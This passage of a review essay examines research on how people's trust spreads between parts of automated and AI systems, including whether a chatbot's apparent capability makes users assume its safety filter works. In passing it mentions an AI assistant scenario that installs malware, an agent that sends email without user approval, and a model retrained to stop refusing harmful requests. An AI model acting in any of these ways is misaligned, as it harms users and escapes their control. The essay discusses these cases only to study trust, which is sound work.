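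Mehta and colleagues addressed this problem by repeating their analysis without the pilot. The effect hardly changed, at 0.19 for the remaining people and devices together. For the devices alone, the correlation between reading about the error and trust was −0.48 among Americans and −0.26 among Indians. So reading about a pilot's mistake lowered trust in flaps and landing gear, which had not failed. Loss of trust also seems to spread from devices to people. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave 392 people in the same two countries the story about the oxygen masks, and trust in people on the flight fell too.

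Winter and colleagues consider it somewhat illogical for passengers to let one part's failure affect their trust in the others. That seems harsh, because the same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear, so a passenger who sees one fail and has no other information should probably trust both a little less. The experiments show a spillover, but not that it is unwarranted, because they don't establish how large a drop in trust would be reasonable. The gauge experiments are better evidence on that point, since participants could learn how reliable each aid was.

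Feelings seem to play a large part. Of the traits Rice and colleagues tested, only how negatively people felt when automated devices fail predicted who lost trust in the working devices. It accounted for 21% of the variation on the plane and 18% in the car. Age, sex, income, education and experience of automation did not predict the loss of trust. The plane analysis started with 12 possible predictors and only 49 people, which makes chance findings more likely, but the car analysis found the same predictor. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, the link between the pilot's error and trust in the devices almost disappeared after they took account of how people felt about the situation. However, they asked about feelings and trust in the same questionnaire, so distrust may have caused some of the bad feelings.

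If mood leads people to extend distrust from one part of a system to another, the pleasure of using a good chatbot might lead them to extend trust in the same way, although these experiments tested only bad moods.

### When people keep the parts separate

In the earliest experiments, by contrast, failures in one part of a system did not reduce trust in the reliable parts, according to Lopez and colleagues. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People could control each subsystem by hand or leave it to automation.

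In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) used a similar simulation and found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same system or to other systems. If the same holds for a chatbot, trust in the main model's answers would spread to its trained refusals, which the same network produces, but not to a separate filter. That would largely defeat the first premise, at least for people who know where one component ends and the next begins, which a customer looking at a single chat window does not know.

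The evidence for this boundary may also be weak. Lee and colleagues tried to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II* in 2021. FORRT's online record of replications lists only this attempt and marks it as failed because the patterns in the data did not match the original.

Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why the plant experiments and the gauge experiments disagree. Participants at the plant came back for several sessions over several days, while most later participants had less than an hour with their aids. The gauge experiments also often involved time pressure or a second task, which leaves people little freedom to decide how to use each aid. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody has yet tested them properly. *Trust in systems* (Atchley, Barr and colleagues, 2024), a review whose topics include contagion, also reports many unresolved inconsistencies in research on trust.

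Helping people tell a system's parts apart has done little to stop distrust of one part from spreading to the others. Kluck and colleagues gave some participants four similar drones and others four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. In both groups, one bad drone lowered trust in the good ones. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave people feedback on how each aid had performed. People then trusted the aids to different degrees, as they should, but the unreliable aid still lowered trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues, who reviewed both experiments, concluded that people had noticed the differences between the drones but still thought of each one as just another drone.

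The researchers tried using different voices instead. Eighty-two students used a simulated app to adjust the lights in four rooms, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials, but the living-room lights failed 40% of the time over the next 48, and the assistant announced each failure. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block.

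With four voices, trust in the living room, where the automation failed, fell from 45 to 24, while average trust in the other rooms barely changed, from 45 to 42. This is component-specific trust. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from 46 to 65. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as a form of system-wide trust, because the failure of one part changed opinions of all of them. However, the rise is a contrast effect, the opposite of contagion, because the reliable rooms looked better beside the unreliable one. The rise also made the students' trust better calibrated, since the other rooms' automation never made a mistake and warranted trust far above 46.

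The voices had no reliable effect on what the students did. Students who heard one voice increased their automation of the good rooms from 34% of trials to 51%, while those who heard four stayed at about 35%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Both groups used the faulty living-room aid less. Separate voices may therefore affect how much trust people report more than how much they rely on the system.

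There is little evidence that trust spreads more easily between parts that do related work. On the imagined flights, distrust spread to parts very unlike oxygen masks, such as seat-back screens, and, in the pilot's case, from a person to machines. The parts of a robot swarm do share a job. According to *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, people thought that a swarm searched its terrain and found its targets less efficiently when more of its members had degraded. But a swarm with broken members probably does search less well, so this is partly an accurate judgement of the whole.

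### Does a good part raise trust in a weak one?

Nearly all of this evidence is about a bad aid lowering trust in good ones. The argument about AI products depends on a good aid raising trust in bad ones, which does not follow from this evidence.

We might expect distrust to spread from one part of a system to another more readily than trust does. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even when it didn't affect the whole plant's performance. When a system normally works, people learn more from a failure than from another success. A pilot who wrongly distrusts a good aid wastes some time checking it, but one who wrongly trusts a bad aid may crash, so it can be sensible to extend distrust more quickly than trust. An experiment that starts with perfect aids and high trust also leaves little room for trust to rise.

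The clearest evidence of an upward effect comes from *Multi-device trust transfer* (Okuoka, Enami and colleagues, 2022), which showed computer-animated videos to 600 people recruited online in Japan. Participants first rated whether they trusted either a self-driving truck or a delivery drone, and whether they thought it would succeed at its task. They then watched a self-driving car park successfully between four cones, and rated the truck or drone again without having seen it attempt the task. Trust in the truck or drone rose, with a partial eta squared of 0.12 for general trust and 0.11 for the expectation that it would succeed.

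Trust rose as much for the drone as for the truck. One participant expected the drone to do well because the parking had been so smooth. A customer who expects a filter to work because the answers are good is reasoning in a very similar way. Similarity between tasks did matter in earlier work by Soh and colleagues, in which one robot did several tasks. Okuoka and colleagues therefore suspect that moving between devices weakened the transfer and hid any effect of similarity.

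The experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing the car succeed, so some of the rise in trust could come from growing used to the task or the scale. The researchers also did not check whether participants realised that the two devices were different, although few could have confused a drone with a car. Several comments suggested that participants saw both as automatic driving. If they assumed that similar software controlled both, some increase in trust was reasonable.

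Okuoka and colleagues also varied who seemed to be in charge. In some videos, a cartoon character floated above the car and then moved to the second device. In others, each device had its own character, with a different name and voice. General trust rose in both cases, but slightly less with separate characters (a difference of 0.012). The number of characters had no clear effect on whether people expected the second device to succeed. A chatbot that shows its filter's notices in the same voice as the main model's answers is more like the videos with a single character.

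In a doctoral experiment, *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) tested whether people's trust in one agent depends on the reliability of another agent beside it. 330 people watched two video feeds from a simulated search of an office building and decided whether each clip showed a terrorist, a bomb, an unconscious civilian or an empty room. Each feed came with recommendations from an agent that was right either 75% or 95% of the time, and nobody told the participants which. Some participants had two 75% agents, some had two 95% agents and some had one of each, so Ross could compare trust in a 75% agent paired with a better one to trust in a 75% agent paired with its equal. Ross predicted that the better agent would raise trust in the poorer one.

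People adjusted to each agent's actual reliability. But in the mixed pairs, the other agent's quality biased both how reliable they thought an agent was and how much they relied on it. The size and even the direction of the bias depended on whether they believed the agents were two humans, two robots of the same type or two different robots. Lopez and colleagues cite Ross for a similar contrast effect, in which a reliable aid seemed more trustworthy beside an unreliable one. If contrast can also make the weaker part seem less trustworthy, a highly capable main model could make a weak filter look worse.

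The evidence for upward spillover consists of one large experiment without a control group, in which a good device raised trust in another, and one dissertation in which the direction of the effect varied. Neither Okuoka and colleagues nor Ross studied a part that exists to prevent harm. The plant experiments of the 1990s concern distrust and its limits, so they do not supply the missing evidence. Upward spillover is a reasonable hypothesis with some support, but it is much less well established than downward spillover.

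### How filters differ from gauges

In the gauge experiments, people could check the aid's advice against the gauge. Chatbot customers can't check a filter this way, because a reply it should have blocked looks like an ordinary one.

The formula for w assumes that people have some idea of each aid's reliability. Customers have almost no idea of the filter's, so any trust they place in it must come from elsewhere, such as the rest of the product, the company's name or a general opinion of filters. The gauge experiments may therefore understate how much a filter's reputation depends on the main model. Exposure adds to this dependence, because customers may see the main model succeed hundreds of times for each time the filter blocks something. An average over everything they have seen is then almost entirely a rating of the main model. The contrast effect also seems less likely, since it needs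 a visible difference between the parts.

Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Eight gauge aids do the same job, so it is convenient to treat them as a unit, but writing answers and blocking threats are different jobs. Many customers may also have no opinion about the filter because they don't know it exists. They may simply believe that the chatbot is safe, which is system-wide trust by default. A questionnaire that asked about the filter by name would tell them it exists, and so change the trust it was meant to measure.

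The shop's engineers are in a better position because they know that the filter is a separate part. Over weeks of work, they could build up a separate record for it, like the operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant. But those operators could see when a subsystem failed, while the engineers would see the filter's misses only if they looked for them.

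## How experience with one AI task changes expectations for the next

Someone who watches several gauges can see that each has its own aid, but a chatbot's users see one assistant that corrects letters, plans trips and describes photographs. They have to judge how well its success at one task predicts its success at the next. Several experiments since 2023 have measured these judgments. They cover tasks rather than safety components, so they test the first premise only indirectly. They are still relevant because people who judged every task afresh would be unlikely to extend their trust to a safety filter, which does a different job.

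### Three tasks with one assistant

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. In it, 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering general-knowledge questions about pictures. Each completed ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200. In each trial, participants either answered for themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the assistant's answer next to the correct one.

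The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. They also had each task come first, second and third equally often. The grammar figure is odd because a sentence is either correct or incorrect, so random guessing would be right about half the time. A participant who noticed could have been right in 70% of the grammar trials by always contradicting the assistant.

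Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next trial right. This rating is the prior, their belief before seeing any evidence from that task. They answered the same question after every trial, and their answer after the tenth is the posterior, their belief at the end of the task. If people formed their expectations afresh for each task, the posterior from one task would not predict the prior for the next.

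It did predict it. For every 10 points by which a participant's posterior was higher, the next prior was about 3 points higher (a coefficient of 0.296). A simpler regression that made no allowance for each person's general tendency to answer high or low gave about 4 points. Suppose two people finish their first task, and one believes that the assistant is right 85% of the time while the other believes 45%. They differ by 40 points, so the first person's prior for the next task should be higher by

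0.296 × 40 ≈ 12 points

Participants who believed more strongly in the assistant let it answer more often. In Biswas and colleagues' regression, a 12-point increase in that belief raises the odds of handing over a trial by about a quarter. Participants who were more confident in their own ability handed over fewer trials.

### How quickly the evidence corrects them

An expectation from an earlier task does little harm if people drop it as soon as the new task proves it wrong. To measure how quickly people did this, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each person held the expectation, so they asked participants what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were correct and if it were incorrect.

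For example, a participant might start at 60% and expect to move to 64% after a correct answer or 54% after a wrong one. Someone who followed the rules of probability would give these answers if the prior were worth nine earlier observations. Call this number n. After trial t, the belief m should then change by

(f − m) / (n + t)

where f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. With m = 0.60, n = 9 and a correct first answer, the change is 0.40/10, or 4 points. In the experiment, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as this formula requires (a coefficient of 0.52).

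Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because answers to hypothetical questions are noisy and this kind of noise makes a regression coefficient look smaller than it is. Under the strictest quality check, Biswas and colleagues could use only 3,430 updates. Looser checks gave much the same result, though, and psychologists who study judgement have long found that people update slowly.

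Slow updating prolongs the carry-over. If the two people who began the second task 12 points apart both had priors worth nine observations, ideal updating would still leave them about 6 points apart after ten trials with identical evidence. People who move half as far would be about 9 points apart. Customers relying on a filter also don't see the correct answer after every trial, as these participants did.

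People who were more willing to trust automation in general also had higher priors, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale. Priors were also higher among people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire, by about 2 points for each point scored. Knowing more about AI therefore did not make people more guarded at the start, which is relevant to downstream developers, who presumably know more about it than most. The more literate participants weren't necessarily wrong, since they may have known that real assistants do such tasks well and could not have known that this one was designed to fail at grammar.

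### Whether a full reset is rational

Biswas and colleagues assume that an ideally rational participant's prior would not depend on the previous task, so they interpret the whole coefficient of 0.296 as a departure from rationality. This interpretation is correct only if an assistant's accuracy at one task carries no information about its accuracy at another.

This seems unlikely for real assistants. Under the correlation model set out earlier for main models and filters, someone who thinks that accuracies at different tasks vary equally and have a correlation of 0.3 should carry over 30% of any difference, which is almost exactly what participants did. The true correlation between ordinary tasks may well be higher, in which case participants carried over too little. Ren and colleagues summarised 12 capability tests in a single score, which would make little sense if models that did well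 on one test did no better on the others.

The experiment can't settle the question, because the researchers chose the accuracies themselves. Somebody who knew the design should have expected lower accuracy after a good first task, since the remaining two tasks average 45% after a first task with 90% accuracy and 75% after one with 30%. The participants could not have known this, so they had to rely on their beliefs about AI systems in general. The coefficient alone doesn't show whether those beliefs were mistaken.

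It is also unclear how much of the 0.296 is spillover. Someone optimistic about AI will give high numbers both after one task and before the next, even if neither answer affects the other. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person's answers only with that same person's other answers, the coefficient fell to 0.041, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That figure is probably too low. An unusually high prior for the second task also tends to raise the posterior after it, which is the starting point for the second move between tasks. Because each person made only two moves, this biases the estimate downward.

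The assistant's actual accuracy gives a better estimate, because the researchers randomized the order of the tasks, so optimists and pessimists were equally likely to have just seen the assistant do well. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the previous task raised people's prior for the next one by 0.088 points, so following the 90% task instead of the 30% task raised it by about 5 points. This spillover was caused by what people saw, but it is considerably smaller than the headline coefficient suggests. People may have carried over a larger share of their beliefs, since their beliefs about the two tasks probably differed by less than the 60 points between the actual accuracies.

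The regression doesn't distinguish a rise after good performance from a fall after bad performance. Comparing people who began with the grammar task to people who did it after the 90% task could separate the two. If the second group started the grammar task with higher expectations, that would be the kind of upward spillover that the argument about AI products depends on. The people who began with grammar would serve as the control group that Okuoka and colleagues' parking experiment lacked.

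*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that people assume too much similarity between tasks. The researchers gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions another agent had answered correctly. Some judged a person and others an AI system, and the researchers had matched the two for accuracy in each subject.

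Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and another person to beat them by only 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from subject to subject than a person's. Actual performance was about equally uneven for both, so at least one of these expectations was wrong. Participants who received feedback adjusted within four to six sets, although they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions too high relative to the equally accurate person. One weakness is that Kelly and colleagues built the "AI system" by picking a language model for each subject to match the human scores, so its profile may not resemble that of any real assistant.

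### What people infer from a single answer

The idea that people's inferences about a model are worth measuring owes much to *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). In it, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan defined a human generalisation function, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after that person has seen its answer to another. To estimate it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

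For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change anyone's expectations about the other. Seeing a correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, had little effect on whether people expected correct arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore had to search for pairs that did produce a change. They trained a small language model to predict when beliefs would change. Here too, wrong answers were predicted to change beliefs about another question more often than right answers, 46% of the time compared with 32%.

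Their main argument concerns how people choose what to use a model for. If h(x) is the share of a model's work that consists of question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

performance in use = Σ h(x) t(x)

People choose which questions to ask a model according to what they believe it can do, so a more capable model can perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its users notice this, ask it only arithmetic questions and always get right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its users see it do advanced calculus and conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they divide their questions equally between arithmetic, elementary calculus and advanced calculus, a third of the answers are wrong.

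Vafa and colleagues then tested how closely eight models' performance matched what people were predicted to expect of them. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest (0.569) when a wrong answer and a missed opportunity mattered equally. When wrong answers mattered so much that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure it would be right, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest (0.392). The researchers concluded that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

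The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers behind it are weak. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. Predicted belief in those wrong answers was a little above 60% for both models, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4. These beliefs came from the small predictive model, applied to 500 sampled pairs of questions, not from people who had used GPT-4. All eight models are also out of date. The method and the point about choice are still useful. That point applies equally to a shop that gives a chatbot access to refunds because it was good at answering questions.

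Later researchers asked why people generalise. Dreyfuss and Raux, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), argue that people assume an AI finds hard what humans find hard, and so infer too much from its failures at easy tasks and its successes at difficult ones. Their laboratory experiments found strong evidence of this. Inferring too much from successes is a rare case of upward spillover that the researchers judge to be excessive, and it describes the chatbot customer well. Someone who sees a model solve a hard problem in seconds may think the product can easily recognise a card number, although a different and much simpler program has to do that.

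A more recent experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a smaller effect. It showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool, for a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

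The two results may be compatible. Anthis and colleagues gave participants a series of diagrams from which to learn where the tool failed, then asked about more diagrams, so participants had less need to guess from one kind of task to another. The small drop in bids also looks like slow updating. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool's success rate to stay the same would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five in ten, a drop of 20 cents, but the actual drop was 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool in the second part, so they had reason to expect a different success rate.

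### Spillover between separate AI systems

These experiments all involve a single assistant, or what appears to be one. The closest evidence on whether trust carries over to a filter from another company comes from studies in which one AI system fails and people then judge a different one.

In 13 experiments with 3,724 people, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023) found that learning of one government algorithm's failure made people expect another algorithm to fail, more than learning of one human's failure made them expect another human to fail. Longoni and colleagues argue that people see AI systems as outsiders who are all much the same, but know from experience that humans differ. One government algorithm's failure gives little reason to expect another's, since agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*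 (2026) reports the same asymmetry in four further experiments but attributes it to a belief that AI can't learn from its errors.

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied people's use of algorithms as well as their opinions of them. Participants used several algorithms for different tasks, such as forecasting and classification. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the bad experience lowers people's sense of what they and AI can achieve together.

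Moral judgements spread in a similar way. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis wrote a story for *The AI Double Standard* (2025) about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, who deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for late work. In a neutral version, the assistant installs ordinary software. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated how likely the assistant was to do various bad things and how likely others of its kind were to do them. In the first experiment, which had 720 participants, the wider group was chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, which had 684, it was all AIs and all humans, and the assistant was named Ezal. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the malicious version.

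| Who misbehaved | Group rated | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share of the assistant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| A human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | All AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | All humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

The rises for the two groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment, but they did in the second. The "double standard" in the paper's title refers to this second result, in which participants held one AI's misconduct against all AIs but did not hold one human's against humanity. They still thought worse of humans. On a scale where higher ratings were worse, they rated AIs in general at 3.61 after reading about the malicious AI, and humans at 4.15 after reading about the malicious human.

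These ratings concern willingness to do harm, so they are more relevant to safety than findings about grammar or trivia. But Manoli and colleagues compared bad conduct only with neutral conduct, so their experiments can't show whether admirable behaviour by one system would raise people's opinion of the rest. The other studies of separate systems also begin with a failure, so, like the gauge-monitoring experiments, they don't show whether trust spreads as distrust does. They do suggest that a customer who sees all AI as much the same might not distinguish a main model from a filter, even after learning that both exist.

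### Accuracy beliefs and safety

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment estimated how likely the assistant was to be right on the next trial. Such an estimate implies nothing about a filter's misses or false alarms. A customer who correctly believes that a chatbot answers 95% of questions well still can't infer from this how it would respond to a request for instructions to make a poison. If it complied, greater accuracy would make the instructions better.

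Beliefs about accuracy still affect safety by changing what people do. Someone who expects good answers hands over more decisions to the system and presumably checks fewer of them, so they are more likely to act on any harmful answer that gets past the filter. This can happen even if they have never formed an opinion about the filter.

People can also judge an AI system's capability separately from its safety when a task makes the danger obvious. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used one AI agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a file, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission, but only 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor. Their wish to approve the agent's actions in advance was 4.65 for the email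 and 2.85 or less for the other tasks. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that a general sense of the agent's competence carried over from job to job, but the wish for control did not. The study is small, and the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five jobs, which may explain part of the fall in trust. The risk in the email was also visible, unlike a filter's misses. Still, when the students later compared the agent with ordinary chatbots, 14 of the 20 called it more capable and 18 called it riskier.

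## Inferring that an AI is safe because it is capable

The students saw OpenClaw as both more capable and riskier, which counts against the second premise, that people read competence as a sign of safety. How strongly it counts depends on what "safe" means, because a customer of the online shop could form three different judgements about its chatbot.

Trust in a customer-service chatbot can rest on three different beliefs. The first is that the chatbot is capable, so it can find a missing parcel and calculate a refund correctly. The second is that it means well, so it wouldn't want to cheat the customer or help a thief. The third is that working safeguards protect the conversation, so something would catch the customer's card number even if the main model mishandled it. Any of these can be true without the others. A main model that has lost its trained refusals is as capable as before but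 will help anybody, and a weak main model may sit behind an excellent filter. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can have intentions, but people readily answer questions about its motives, and their answers correlate with how much they trust it.

The argument about AI products holds only if people infer from a product's capability that working safeguards protect it. Nearly all the research concerns a smaller inference, from capability to good intentions.

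### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality improves people's opinion of other, largely unrelated qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a lecturer who acted either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version also thought better of his looks and accent.

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, apply the idea to AI, arguing that users notice one attractive quality, such as fluent language, politeness or a pleasant interface, and assume that the chatbot is also competent, accurate or trustworthy. Their position paper presents no new data. It starts from a standard account in which trust between people rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. The last two both concern good intentions. The account doesn't cover safeguards such as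 filters, presumably because people don't normally have them.

Researchers can test whether the halo effect applies to AI. If people judge an AI by their general good impression of it, a more intelligent AI should seem better in every respect, and so more moral, more trustworthy and less dangerous.

### Tom and OmegaAI

Myers and Everett tested all three parts of this prediction in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). They ran nine studies with 3,895 people, most of them British, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

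The first four were pilots. In two, people read an optimistic or pessimistic forecast about AI in general, or a description of one AI that was good or bad at a task. In the other two, they rated an AI comparable to current models and then read that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent or much more moral. In all four pilots, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral.

The main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In Study 1a, 695 people read that experts had tested Tom or OmegaAI and found either intelligence or morality to be extremely high or very low. They were asked to assume the experts were entirely correct, then rated from 1 to 7 how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be. High intelligence raised perceived morality (partial eta squared = 0.11).

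In Study 1b, 739 people rated either a human, Tom, or an AI, OmegaAI, that started out very low in a trait such as intelligence. They gave ratings again after that trait rose to a superhuman level, because Tom took a pill or researchers made an advance in machine learning. Based on the coefficients Myers and Everett report, the rise in intelligence increased perceived morality by about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 points for OmegaAI. People therefore inferred morality from intelligence more strongly for the AI, although there is arguably more reason to do so for humans, who depend on cooperation and usually do badly if they ignore other people's interests.

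### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

This inference is partly sensible, because an intelligent AI should know more about moral rules, just as it knows more about tax rules. Myers and Everett therefore distinguished moral competence from moral motivation. Moral competence included knowing moral norms, predicting which actions will turn out badly and explaining why an action was wrong. Moral motivation included wanting to avoid harm, wanting to help others and caring about fairness.

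This time, participants also read a narrower definition of intelligence as only the ability to achieve a goal, whatever the goal might be. Under this definition, an intelligent AI that works for a thief is better at stealing, so describing an AI as intelligent gives no information about its motives.

People still inferred good motives. In Study 2a, 353 people read about an agent of high or low intelligence, and the effect of intelligence on their ratings had a partial eta squared of 0.50 for moral competence and 0.16 for moral motivation. In Study 2b, 362 participants again rated one agent before and after its intelligence rose. The table shows the average changes in their ratings, which are sums of the regression coefficients. The effect size, d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' changes.

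| Rating (1 to 7) | Change for OmegaAI | Change for Tom | d for OmegaAI | d for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.5 | +2.4 | not given | not given |
| Moral motivation | +1.8 | +0.8 | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| Trustworthiness | +2.0 | +0.2 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| Danger | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.17 | 0.29 |

If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.07 would mean that about six people in seven thought OmegaAI's motives had improved, and a d of 0.56 would mean that about five in seven thought Tom's had. Greater intelligence barely changed people's average trust in Tom, perhaps because they can easily imagine a clever, cruel man.

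The 365 people in Study 3 rated directly how the breakthrough had affected each trait, on a slider from −50 (drastically reduced) through 0 (no change) to 50 (drastically increased). They expected moral motivation to rise for both OmegaAI (d = 0.92) and Tom (d = 0.89). People therefore endorse the inference when a question spells it out, so it isn't just an unnoticed side effect of a good impression. Those who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. After controlling for expected changes in motivation, a larger expected rise in moral competence was associated with slightly less trust.

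The effects are large, but OmegaAI's intelligence rose from very low to superhuman, a far greater difference than between any two chatbots that a shop might consider. The low starting point may also exaggerate the rise in motivation ratings. An AI that cannot understand harm can hardly show concern about it, so participants may have rated its motivation low at first because they saw no motives in it, rather than bad ones. Participants also only read about OmegaAI, and Myers and Everett suggest that later experiments should let people watch an AI perform.

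Some evidence about humans conflicts with this. Koverola and colleagues (2022) found that people associated superhuman mental ability with immorality when it came from a brain enhancement. Myers and Everett suggest that an enhanced brain seems unnatural in a way that an upgraded computer does not. This is plausible, but Tom's pill was also a kind of enhancement, and it slightly improved his moral reputation.

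### Perceived danger does not fall

Perceived morality and trust rose with intelligence, as a halo effect would predict. Perceived danger did not reliably fall.

| Study | What participants learned about AI | Perceived danger of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts expect great advances | Rose |
| Pilot B | One AI did well at vaccine research | Fell |
| Pilots C and D | One AI became much more intelligent | Rose |
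| Study 1a | OmegaAI is highly intelligent | No effect |
| Study 1b | OmegaAI became superhumanly intelligent | Did not fall |
| Study 2a | OmegaAI is very good at achieving goals | No effect |
| Study 2b | OmegaAI became very good at achieving goals | Fell slightly |
| Study 3 | The same, with direct questions about the change | Rose |

Even the two falls are weak evidence. Myers and Everett stopped describing the AI as making a breakthrough in vaccine research in later studies, because such a breakthrough is good as well as clever. They also call the evidence for the small fall in Study 2b weak.

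Their explanation is that intelligence makes an AI seem both better intentioned, which reduces fear, and more powerful, which increases it. That fits Study 3, where people who expected a larger improvement in motives expected a smaller increase in danger. It also explains how someone can trust an AI more and fear it more at the same time.

Myers and Everett conclude that a halo effect alone cannot explain their results. Their best argument concerns danger. A weaker argument is that raising morality increased perceived intelligence more than raising intelligence increased perceived morality, whereas a simple halo should make the two effects equal. But in Study 1b this was true only for Tom. For OmegaAI, the two effects were about 1.0 and 1.1 points, close to what a simple halo would produce.

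These figures also allow a rough estimate of s, the weight people give to capability when they estimate safety. On a scale from 1 to 7, OmegaAI's perceived intelligence could rise by at most 6 points in Study 2b, while its perceived moral motivation rose by 1.75. If a point means as much on one scale as on the other, then

s ≥ 1.75 / 6 ≈ 0.29

If perceived intelligence rose by only 3 points, s would be 0.58. But if safety means the absence of danger, the same calculation puts s between 0.06 and 0.13, or below zero in the studies where danger rose. Since 0.3 was a fairly generous estimate of the true correlation for filters from other sources, people seem to infer too much when they think about an AI's motives and too little, if anything, about its dangers. The estimate is crude, and it concerns OmegaAI's own character rather than a filter. Still, it shows that whether the second premise is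 true depends on whether researchers ask about motives or dangers.

### Being right for the wrong reason

Myers and Everett interpret their results in light of the orthogonality thesis, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong set out in 2012 and 2013. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that anyone who truly understands moral reasons must be at least somewhat motivated by them. If so, greater intelligence might lead to good motives.

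The thesis is about what is possible, so intelligence and good behaviour can still go together in practice. Myers and Everett cite evidence that they do in current AI systems, where more capable models agree more closely with human moral intuitions, although the correlations between capability and safe behaviour were much more mixed. They attribute the link to deliberate work by companies, which train their models on human preferences, hire people to attack them and fix the flaws this reveals. A customer who infers that a chatbot is safe because it is clever may therefore be right that it is safe, but its safety would come from this work rather than from its intelligence.

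Trusting an AI for the wrong reason matters when circumstances change. Suppose the shop switches to an open model that handles refunds just as well, but that someone has trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Customers who trusted the old chatbot because it was clever will trust the new one just as much, while those who trusted it because its maker had tested it would want to know who made the new one. Myers and Everett add that if voters and politicians think smarter AI is automatically safer, they may stop demanding the work that makes it safer.

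They also argue that current training doesn't justify inferring good motives, because it produces compliant behaviour rather than real concern for people. This seems less important for the shop's customer, who mainly needs the chatbot to refuse the thief. But believing that the chatbot has good character could lead the customer to expect sensible behaviour in situations that nobody trained it for.

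### People who look for problems and trust more

Participants in these experiments never used OmegaAI. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a real chatbot produced problematic, questionable or unfair responses. These participants could ask it anything and flag whatever troubled them. They held 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on subjects from their everyday lives.

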